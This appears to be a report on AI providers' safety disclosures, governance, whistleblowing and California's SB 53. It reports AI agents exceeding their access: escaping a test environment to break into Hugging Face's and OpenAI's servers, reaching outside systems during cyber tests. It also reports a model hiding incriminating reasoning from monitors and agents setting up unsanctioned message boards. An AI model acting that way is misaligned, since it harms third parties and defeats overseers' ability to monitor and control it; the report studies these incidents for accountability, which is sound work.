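Google's own statements fit the second explanation better. A May version of the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) promised a detailed technical report once the model series was generally available. Google still called the model a "preview", but people could already use or misuse it through two groups of Google products. Tying the report to general availability also lets a company postpone its own deadline by keeping the "preview" label.

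xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, and xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) carries the date 20 August. That is when xAI last updated the card, so an earlier version may have existed. Google DeepMind's index has the same weakness, since it gives one date per card, which may be the date of publication or of the latest update. For Gemini 2.5 Pro it gives 27 June 2025, three months after the release. A reader who saw only the index could not tell whether the first card was late.

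Anthropic and OpenAI publish change logs for their cards. Two days after publishing its card for Fable 5, Anthropic corrected several figures that were labelled "Mythos" instead of "Fable". OpenAI corrected some of Astra's health scores 19 days after publication because it had set up the test wrongly. Neither correction concerned adversarial testing, but both show that a card's numbers can be wrong on release day, when most people read it.

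OpenAI also removed a chart from a section on how the model reasons about being graded or monitored. It said this was "to reduce confusion", and it added examples of the behaviour at the same time. The removal could have been meant to soften an unwelcome result, but OpenAI's other changes that day make this less likely. It expanded its account of the limits of its alignment tests and wrote that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability. OpenAI could have removed the doubt by keeping the old chart in an appendix.

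Companies also retire tests. OpenAI dropped two prompt-injection tests and Anthropic dropped a cyber benchmark, both because recent models score near the maximum. This is sensible, since such tests no longer distinguish good models from better ones. But an old test could still show that a model had become worse, and a provider could keep running it and report the score in one line.

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish some unflattering results. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. OpenAI reports that Astra is better than its predecessor at keeping incriminating information out of its written reasoning, which makes it harder to monitor. The companies may still have left out other negative results.

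Test results may also come from a different version of the model than the one released. Anthropic says its results come from the final version unless the card states otherwise. It also says that outside evaluators test different versions, some without the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. Early access gives evaluators time to find problems before release, and the provider time to fix them. But the provider may change the model again after testing, and a safeguard that withstood the evaluators' attacks could be weaker in the released product.

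Providers sometimes omit incidents by accident. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed the three incidents that the lawmakers later asked about, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cyber tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed a fourth incident, which the company's first search had not found because the AI agent doing it missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic said it had used an agent because there was so much material and it wanted to publish quickly.

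Anthropic found the missing transcripts in August while preparing records for METR, the outside evaluator. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further case of similar or greater severity. It also says it has told all affected parties, which answers one of the lawmakers' questions. The lawmakers had good reason to ask whether three was the full number. The discovery also suggests that preparing for an outside review can reveal problems before the reviewer reads anything, regardless of who controls what the reviewer may later publish.

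### Models in use before release

The fourth incident, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The public heard about it in September. Companies normally publish a system card when they release the product, so outsiders can't use it to learn about risks while the company is still testing the model or using it internally.

OpenAI's card for Astra describes the period before release. At first, staff could use the model only under restrictions, and it had to pass alignment tests before OpenAI made it more widely available inside the company as a coding agent. OpenAI encrypted the saved copies of the model, monitored its use of tools and paused work that did not meet the new rules. These are substantial measures for a model that OpenAI rates as "Critical" in cybersecurity, its highest level. But the section on internal use doesn't give dates for either the restricted or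 the wider access, so a reader cannot work out how long employees were using Astra before the public learned how OpenAI was controlling it.

Anthropic's periodic risk reports can cover a model before its release. The August *Risk Report* (2026) has sections on unreleased models and on the review a model must pass before internal use. It refers to one model only as "Model 2", so outsiders can read Anthropic's assessment but cannot match the model by name to a product they might later use.

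## What do providers reveal about who can hold them to account?

An internal review of a new model protects people only if someone involved can block the model. Each provider's safety framework is the main public source on who has that power. The Future of Life Institute compared these frameworks for its index, using evidence up to 3 June 2026.

### Who can stop a release

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group with members from several teams reviews the test results and advises whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject this advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee is told about the decision and can reverse it. The institute's reviewers want OpenAI to remove leadership's power to overrule the group. The committee's power to reverse decisions partly addresses their concern, but it is most useful if the committee learns of a disagreement before the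 release.

Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer who approves the development and release of models. The chief executive makes the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate. Once they approve a risk report, they must promptly share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, along with their decision and internal feedback. The trust has five members with no financial stake in Anthropic and can eventually choose most of the board. The institute found it unclear whether either body can veto a release.

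Both bodies must approve, however, if Anthropic goes ahead largely because competitors' models pose similar risks anyway. A check is sensible here because a company under commercial pressure will be tempted to use that argument. Since April 2026 the trust can also request an outside review of a risk report, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic's log of policy changes.

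Google says only that "the appropriate governance function" must accept the remaining risk before a release. An earlier version of its framework named some internal councils as examples. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer approves releases and also oversees the risk assessments behind them. The board supervises compliance in general, but Meta's framework gives it no stated power over releases.

xAI doesn't say who decides. It does say that a model's expected benefits may outweigh the risks that a test has found, so a bad result need not stop a release. Even xAI's legal status was hard to follow. In May 2024 it stopped being a benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose, but a year later it was still describing itself as one in court.

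| Provider | Who approves a release | Who can overrule them | What the board or trust receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | The board's safety committee | Information on the process and decisions |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive | Unclear, except when competitors' risks are a major reason | The decision, risk report and internal feedback |
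| Google DeepMind | An unnamed "governance function" | Not stated | Not stated |
| Meta | Chief AI Officer | Not stated | Not stated, beyond general oversight |
| xAI | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and the French provider Mistral have no safety framework that could answer these questions. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Mistral objected to the index, arguing that businesses can add their own safety controls to its open-weight models and that it is also risky for a handful of companies to decide in private what is safe. But open weights don't reveal who at Mistral decided to release a model, and Mistral cannot take the weights back.

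Even the fuller frameworks show who could stop a release but not whether anyone has tried. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 went a little further by recording that the advisory group had reviewed the evidence and placed the model in the "High" risk category. A record of advice that leadership had rejected would be more informative.

### Promises to pause

AI companies can change the safety rules they set for themselves. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0 of the policy, from 24 February 2026, dropped this requirement. Many of Anthropic's safety plans are now goals in its public roadmap rather than commitments.

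Anthropic gave several reasons. Its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. Slower laboratory studies gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. Governments had also done less than Anthropic had hoped, and one company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards alone. The company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider, reported in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

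Uncertainty about thresholds is a weak reason to drop a promise to pause, because a company that cannot tell whether a model is dangerous could just as well wait. The point about impossible safeguards is stronger, because openly withdrawing a promise is better than keeping it in name only. Anthropic says it could have defined the higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

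Anthropic could have announced the withdrawal more plainly, though. Its long post about version 3.0 never uses the word "pause". The company's policy page offers marked-up comparisons for every other revision since May 2025, but not for this one, which was a complete rewrite. Five weeks later, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but that isn't a commitment, since any company has the same freedom.

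People also disagree about how firm the original promise was. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, points out that the company could always revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might do so if competitors made no similar commitments. The post concedes that readers could easily think the promise was binding, and that Anthropic is responsible for this. In a reply, a critic recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, also describe the old pause rule as a commitment. If employees gave such assurances privately, a warning in the policy's text was not enough to correct them.

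OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened their promises to pause, according to the Future of Life Institute's reviewers. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards in response to the risks from other companies' models, but it must acknowledge this publicly, keep the overall risk of severe harm from rising, and remain more protective than those companies. The reviewers say Google has effectively cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and chose reviewers who share many of its concerns, but readers can check the reviewers' criticism against the published frameworks.

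Companies can still slow down without having promised to. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing their reinforcement learning after a series of incidents in 2026, according to *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). But without a rule set in advance, outsiders have little basis for judging whether a company slowed down enough. Both companies also say they would support an industry-wide pause if well-resourced competitors in several countries, including China, stopped verifiably and at the same time, but neither has committed to pausing first.

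### How a serious incident became public

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped from their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July and that Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its own data was affected. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible, and on 21 July it said so publicly.

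OpenAI went public a day after it discovered the attack. This was eight days after the attack peaked, because OpenAI's monitoring had failed to alert staff. The disclosure would still be prompt under a reporting deadline that runs from discovery, so such a deadline gives companies with poor monitoring more time. The victim may then have to disclose the incident first, as Hugging Face did.

The detailed accounts took longer. Hugging Face published its account on 29 July, and OpenAI staff presented theirs at a security conference on 5 August. On 26 August OpenAI released its 37-page *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, in which the company says it also brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. Forlini found the report less technical than Hugging Face's, with no code and without the prompt OpenAI had given the agents.

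METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on the same day. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had spent six days at OpenAI. They started with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they pointed out that the evidence was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them 1,196 transcripts found with a simpler and broader search. METR estimates that the agents in its final set wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages between agents. If the investigators had visited only once, they would have had to rely much more on OpenAI's selection.

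OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's report. It withheld some details of how it had trained and used the main model involved, and it allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in METR's private report. But METR had secured the right to describe the terms of its access, and it states at the top of the report that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. This gives readers an outsider's opinion on whether the missing material matters, although they cannot see it themselves.

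The limits on scope were more serious. METR investigated only the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July. It did not cover earlier incidents in training, the agents' later breach of OpenAI's own systems, or OpenAI's internal investigation and plans to prevent a repeat. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. The investigation is therefore good evidence about what the agents did, but not about why OpenAI took a week to notice or whether the fixes work.

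METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It admits that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, even though some of the agents in the attack ran on that model, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Cotra, one of the investigators, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that others can judge their work. METR published its methods but not its prompts or code.

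The company still chose whether to invite anyone. METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

A government body, the UK AI Security Institute, has also disclosed such incidents, in a report on unsanctioned behaviour by AI agents during cyber testing. METR refers to this report when noting that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards.

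### Reporting channels for staff

Employees may notice a problem long before an outside investigator does. Of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, only Anthropic and OpenAI publish their full whistleblowing policies. Google and Meta described theirs in answers to the institute's survey, but journalists and job applicants cannot read the full terms. A private policy can still be a good one. Google's protects employees who go to the media responsibly when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent, a protection the institute did not find in Anthropic's.

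Anthropic's whistleblowing policy covers breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It bans retaliation and lets people who report anonymously exchange messages with investigators. It also protects staff who report that the company has deceived regulators or outside evaluators. The institute found no deadline for replying to whistleblowers. OpenAI's policy requires an acknowledgement within seven days and an update within three months, but the institute found no two-way anonymous channel and no explicit protection for reporting AI risks to specialised outside safety bodies.

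The institute also found no sign that any of the nine companies measures how well its whistleblowing channel works, for example by tracking outcomes, appeals and retaliation. It cites Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens as more open about their internal systems, and notes that some large companies publish yearly whistleblowing statistics. These statistics would not help attackers, so AI providers have little excuse for withholding them.

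Non-disparagement agreements can undo much of this protection by forbidding people, usually departing employees, to criticise the company. Someone who reported a danger internally and got no response may be unable to tell the public. Anthropic gave up such clauses in severance agreements in 2024, and under its policy no non-disparagement clause will prevent staff from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause exists. Being able to reveal the clause matters because a secret one would hide the reason for someone's silence.

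Meta promises to protect employees who report concerns in good faith, but it has enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook. An emergency arbitration ruling bars her from promoting her memoir or disparaging the company, with a $50,000 penalty for each breach. Meta's AI staff could reasonably take her case as a warning, although it is not about the safety of frontier models. At OpenAI, disputes over non-disparagement terms and the company's power to take back departing employees' shares led to a public campaign in June 2024 for stronger whistleblower rights.

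### The OpenAI dismissals

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. The three denied wrongdoing in an open letter on 8 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026).

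*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that OpenAI replied the next day, saying an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work requires a high degree of trust, but it gave no further details.

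Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for the way he communicated with METR, which the company itself had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. The letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

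These accounts conflict more over motive than over events. Korbak's job could have included talking to METR, and he could still have shared something OpenAI's rules did not allow. A company that lets evaluators see confidential records also needs its staff to respect the limits on that access. But OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers shared or which rule they broke, so outsiders cannot tell whether dismissal was proportionate. A better whistleblowing policy might not have helped Korbak, since by his account he was doing assigned work rather than reporting misconduct.

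The researchers also fear that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak openly about safety. This could happen even if the dismissals were justified. METR's investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and found those conversations helpful. Employees who don't know what they are allowed to say may tell the next investigator less.

According to Bot Mutiny, the letter was addressed to OpenAI's Mission Advisory Council and to two bodies with a role in its release decisions, the Safety Advisory Group and the Safety and Security Committee. The committee's members are much better placed than the public to ask for the messages and the investigation's findings.

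## How complete are these disclosures when companies are compared?

Readers can't easily judge from one company's documents whether it has disclosed a lot or a little. Four research groups have each asked a single set of questions about many companies or products, but the groups measure different things.

### How the comparisons work

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies that develop foundation models, which are general-purpose models that others can build on. It used 100 yes-or-no indicators covering what went into each company's flagship model, the model itself, and its use after release. A company earns a point when it publishes enough information about a practice, whether or not the practice is good. Two researchers scored every indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then object or publish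 more, which raised the average score by almost ten points. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three years, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each. This December 2025 edition is still the latest on the index's official page (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

The Future of Life Institute grades safety practices as well as disclosure. For its July 2026 index, staff gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators in six domains, and five of the companies answered a survey. Seven outside experts then gave the companies letter grades, each in the domains that matched their expertise. A company's grade in each domain is the average of the experts' grades, and its overall grade is the average of its domain grades. Anthropic's C+ was the best overall grade.

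In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at the non-profit SaferAI scored 12 safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0% on a criterion means the framework does not mention the practice, and 100% means it meets the highest possible standard. Overall scores ranged from 8% for the Canadian company Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%.

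*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers products rather than companies. It documents six categories of information, including evaluation and safety, for 30 AI agents, which are systems that use a model to carry out tasks with some independence. The distinction matters because a company can build an agent on someone else's model, and that model's system card may contain nothing about how the agent behaves. The researchers chose widely used agents because these probably have the most impact, so their findings may not hold for smaller products.

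The table compares the main providers, plus IBM because it scored highest on transparency. The second column of figures counts only the transparency points for risks, safeguards and monitoring after release, which are the most relevant to security and adversarial testing.

| Company | Transparency index (of 100) | Risk, safeguard and monitoring points (of 17) | Future of Life Institute: overall | Risk assessment | Governance | Information sharing | SaferAI: framework |
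|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 11 | C+ | C+ | B | B+ | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35 | 12 | C | C+ | C | B- | 33% |
| Google | 41 | 6 | C | C+ | C- | B- | 20% |
| Meta | 31 | 3 | D+ | D+ | D+ | D+ | 21% |
| xAI | 14 | 0 | F | D- | F | D | 16% |
| Alibaba | 26 | 0 | D- | F | D- | D | No framework |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 2 | F | F | F | D- | No framework |
| Mistral | 18 | 4 | F | F | F | D- | No framework |
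| Z.ai | Not scored | Not scored | D- | F | F | D | No framework |
| IBM | 95 | 16 | Not graded | Not graded | Not graded | Not graded | Not scored |

Two of the sources are slightly inconsistent. In one passage, Wan and colleagues give Anthropic a score of 43 and Meta 28, which differ from the scores in their table. Only the table's scores produce their stated average of 40.69. The Future of Life Institute gives OpenAI a C in its table and a C+ in its text. OpenAI's average of 2.28 is just below 2.3, the usual boundary for a C+.

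### Security, testing and accountability

The total transparency score is a poor guide to what a company discloses about security and testing. OpenAI's total is lower than Google's, but OpenAI earned twice as many of the 17 relevant points. Most of the other indicators cover topics like training data, computing power and who uses the model. A company gets as much credit for disclosing how much water it used in training as for describing how it protects its weights.

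Eight of the 13 companies in the transparency index describe measures against the theft or unauthorised release of their weights. Judging by the scores, the other five appear to be Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta, Midjourney and xAI. The first three had openly released the weights of the assessed models anyway. Earlier research found that 11 of 16 companies that made a security pledge to the Biden administration had published nothing about it by the end of 2024. Wan and colleagues say the index prompted some of the new disclosures.

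A company can earn that point with a fairly general description, but SaferAI gave more credit for detail. Amazon scored 74% for its security measures, which it describes in nearly three pages that name particular encryption standards. Anthropic and OpenAI scored 40%, Meta 10% and xAI 0%. Scores were lower for showing that the measures are strong enough. Amazon got 50%, and eight of the 12 companies got 10% or less. The Future of Life Institute did not grade the protection of model weights because companies rarely publish enough to assess it.

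Companies are much more open about testing what their models can do than about testing what could go wrong. Twelve of the 13 companies in the transparency index published capability tests of their flagship model. Only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and reported the results at release. Five named the outside parties they had hired to evaluate risks, but Google, Meta and xAI did not. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evidence of how well their safeguards work, and no company published the code and prompts needed to repeat those tests. Wan and colleagues suggest that one reason for the imbalance is that good capability results help to sell a model, while reported risks could be used against the company in court.

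The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each a C+ for risk assessment. They praised the range of OpenAI's tests and Anthropic's work on models that scheme against their developers. But they found almost no truly independent review of the companies' own tests, and no company had put the flagship model under review through a human uplift trial, an experiment that measures how much a model helps people cause harm. OpenAI was the only company to explain how its outside testing related to internal use, and it said the testing did not finish until after a period of broad use inside the company.

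The governance grades vary more, from Anthropic's B to an F for four companies. SaferAI also found its largest gap in governance, where the median score was 20% but a company that adopted the best commitment on each criterion would get 75%. OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver scored 90% for board oversight of risk, and the Emirati company G42 scored 90% for promising a yearly external audit. Seven of the 12 companies, including OpenAI and Meta, scored 0% for internal audit. Companies could copy these arrangements from each other, or from banks, without waiting for new research.

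The information-sharing grades are harder to interpret. Anthropic got its B+ partly because it was the only company to publish both its system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives) and a full description of how its models should behave. But the grades also cover lobbying on AI safety laws and whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company that publishes a great deal could therefore lose marks for its lobbying or for not endorsing the statement.

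### Weaknesses of the scores

The average transparency score fell from 58 to 40, which Stanford HAI presented as a decline in transparency, but only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. Another 55 were new, and several of the rest became stricter. For example, a company no longer gets a point for saying that its language model can generate text. It now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for.

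The group of companies also changed. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5 points. The nine companies scored in both years lost only five or six points on average, so most of the fall comes from scoring different companies. Some of those nine changed much more, with IBM gaining 31 points and the business-software company Writer gaining 16, while Mistral lost 37 and Meta lost 29.

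Some companies did become less open by any standard. In 2024 OpenAI explained how it used automated filters and human reviewers to detect misuse, and when it would warn, suspend or ban a user. Wan and colleagues found much less about enforcement in OpenAI's card for o3, the model they scored in 2025. OpenAI also stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power.

Companies that submitted their own reports scored much higher. Seven did so, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, and they averaged 54 points. The researchers compiled reports on the other six from public sources, with help from an AI agent, and these companies averaged 25. A company that writes its own report can publish facts that outsiders could not have found, but companies that decline to write one may also be more secretive in general. To separate the two explanations, the researchers looked at six indicators that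 depend on public material, such as a change log or terms of use. Companies with their own reports averaged 4.6 out of six and the others 3.5, which suggests that both explanations are partly right. Anthropic did not write its own report, though its staff discussed the draft with the researchers, so the index may understate its lead over OpenAI.

The four companies that sell mainly to businesses also scored higher, averaging 68 points against 30 for those that serve both businesses and consumers, perhaps because business customers ask more questions. Frontier companies may find it hard to follow IBM, which scored 95. IBM said its model cost about $10 million to build, and a company that has spent far more on a frontier model has more to lose by explaining how it was built.

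The Future of Life Institute lets its expert reviewers decide how much each indicator counts within a domain. It keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether one strict reviewer pulled an average down. Reviewers also interpreted missing information differently. Some saw little to evaluate in the whistleblowing records of DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation at those companies.

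SaferAI fixed its weights in advance and published a quotation and its reasoning for each of its 780 scores, which makes the scores easier to dispute. However, its method rewards firm wording. Meta scored 21% to Google DeepMind's 20% because Meta made more explicit commitments. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also counts research and model cards, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third, and discloses this possible conflict of interest.

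A company can document a practice well and still do it badly or not at all. SaferAI gave xAI 75% for its commitment to tell the public about risks, but noted that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card despite having promised to share evaluation results. Google DeepMind scored 12% for governance, partly because its framework does not name the bodies that make decisions. Those bodies may be excellent, but the public cannot tell. The transparency index has the same problem, since IBM earned a point for publishing safety scores between 0.81 and 0.87 for seven kinds of harm and would have earned it even if the scores had been terrible.

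The comparisons also go out of date quickly. SaferAI scored a version of Anthropic's policy that still contained the promise to pause, and the transparency index covers the flagship models of May 2025. The Future of Life Institute's evidence predates the system cards for Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra.

### Where the comparisons agree

Despite these differences, the scores rank companies in broadly the same order. Anthropic and OpenAI lead the main providers in the Future of Life Institute's grades, in SaferAI's scores and on the 17 relevant transparency points. xAI does worse than Google and Meta in all three, and DeepSeek and Alibaba do badly wherever researchers scored them. This agreement is a little weaker than it looks, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for one of its six domains. However, the transparency index uses its own indicators, and its results on risks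 and safeguards are similar.

The comparisons also agree that companies are fairly willing to describe their policies, less willing to publish results, and least willing to release evidence that others could check. Nine of the 13 companies in the transparency index listed the risks they had considered, four reported test results at release, and only IBM published enough for others to repeat its risk tests. SaferAI found a similar pattern in the frameworks. Most companies describe safeguards against misuse, but none sets a measurable target for them, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%, and none shows that its safeguards are good enough.

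Independent checks are scarce in every comparison that covered them, and some promises have become weaker. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outside red teams test its safeguards. By August xAI said only, in its framework, that it "may" give outside red teams unredacted versions of its publications. All 12 companies scored 0% on a commitment to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. Evaluators have to negotiate for that freedom, as METR did with partial success for the Hugging Face investigation.

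## What do American laws and federal pledges require?

The binding American rules on frontier models come mainly from the states. The first was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires providers to publish some information and send more, confidentially, to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Each large provider must write and publish its own safety rules, and faces a penalty for breaking them. The law itself sets almost no safety standards.

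### Who must disclose what in California

SB 53 covers any provider that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A provider is "large", and has more duties, if it and its affiliated companies together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. An earlier version of the bill set this figure at $100 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

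| What | From whom | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large providers | The public | Yearly review; major changes published within 30 days |
| Basic release report, including intended uses, restrictions and a way to contact the provider | All covered providers | The public | By the release |
| Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | Large providers | The public | By the release |
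| Summary of assessments of risks from internal use | Large providers | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the provider sets |
| Critical safety incident | All covered providers | Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery |
| Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All covered providers | An appropriate authority, such as the police | Within 24 hours of discovery |

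SB 53's penalties go up to $1 million per violation and apply only to large providers, and only the Attorney General can sue for them. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still report incidents, but the law sets no fine if it fails to. Even for a large provider just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Unless the state can prove many violations, bad publicity is probably the stronger deterrent.

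The release report is due when a provider makes a new or substantially modified model available to third parties. Giving outsiders access mainly so they can help develop or evaluate the model does not trigger the requirement, and neither does use by the provider's own staff, however widespread.

### Safety frameworks and release reports

A large provider's framework must describe the provider's approach to ten subjects, most of them about catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its provider's or user's control. This definition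 excludes many of the things customers worry about, such as whether a thief could read their stored requests.

The framework must describe how the provider protects unreleased model weights from outsiders and its own staff. SB 53 does not specify which attackers the protection should stop, so a provider that planned to keep out only amateurs could probably comply if it described its practices and followed them. The framework must also cover how the provider uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards, and each release report must state how far they were involved, but a provider could apparently comply by reporting that they were not involved at all. According to the Assembly's analysis, legislators had dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 to satisfy the bill's opponents.

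Since a large provider can be penalised for breaking its own framework, it has a reason to keep its promises vague. Google's list of security measures that "may include, for example" background checks would be very hard to breach. Providers can also legally weaken or drop a promise, such as a commitment to pause, if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Most providers can use their system cards as release reports, because SB 53 allows the required information to appear in a larger document. But the law requires only summaries of the risk assessments and their results, so a provider could report that a safeguard stopped 98% of attacks without revealing how many times the attackers tried each request.

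SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the provider manages it. It exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. This exemption could matter for Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which the company overlooked contractor platforms where the biological-weapons filters were off. Anthropic may well have believed what it wrote, but a court would also have to decide whether it was reasonable not to check those platforms.

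### Redactions

A provider may redact the documents it publishes under SB 53 only where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. In the published version, the provider must describe the kind of information it removed and justify the removal, as far as it can without revealing what the redaction protects. It must keep the unredacted information for five years.

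Suppose a framework limits how fast data can leave the servers that hold the weights, and the provider redacts the speed. The provider could add a note explaining that the figure is a technical limit, and that a thief who knew it could copy the weights just slowly enough to avoid an alarm. Readers would then know that the limit exists and why the number is hidden. They learn less from Anthropic's August risk report, which redacts caveats on six of ten security controls without identifying the six. SB 53 might permit even this kind of redaction in a document it covers, if naming the controls would show attackers which ones to probe.

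Providers do not have to give the state the full text, and no official approves redactions in advance. The five-year rule is still useful, because an investigator who doubts a redaction can demand the original and compare it with the redacted version.

The rule covers passages that a provider redacts from a document, not facts it never included, so a provider can leave an unwelcome test result out of a summary. The only limit is the ban on misleading statements, and to challenge the omission, someone outside the company would have to suspect that the result existed.

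### Which incidents count

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury, loss of control of a model with the same result, and harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises. The fourth is a model deceiving its provider to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

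Under these definitions, if a foreign state stole the weights of the most capable American model and nobody was hurt, SB 53 would not require the provider to report the theft. The law's protections for staff use a wider definition, which includes thefts that lead only to property damage, but that definition does not extend the duty to report.

OpenAI's agents exposed a similar gap when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that OpenAI had no duty to report the attack, partly because SB 53 excludes the kind of safety evaluation the company was running. But the exclusion covers only tests designed to make a model deceive its provider, and OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. The attack might therefore have fallen under the fourth definition, but only if the agents had deceived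 OpenAI in a way that showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. According to Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026), the state concluded that the attack did not meet the reporting threshold.

The public may never hear of an incident that a provider reports. Incident reports, internal-use summaries and employees' reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act, which lets people request documents from state agencies. The legislature reasoned that publication could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is convincing while a flaw remains unfixed but much less so afterwards, and the exemption has no end date. The state may pass the reports to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report for the governor and legislature,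 with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed.

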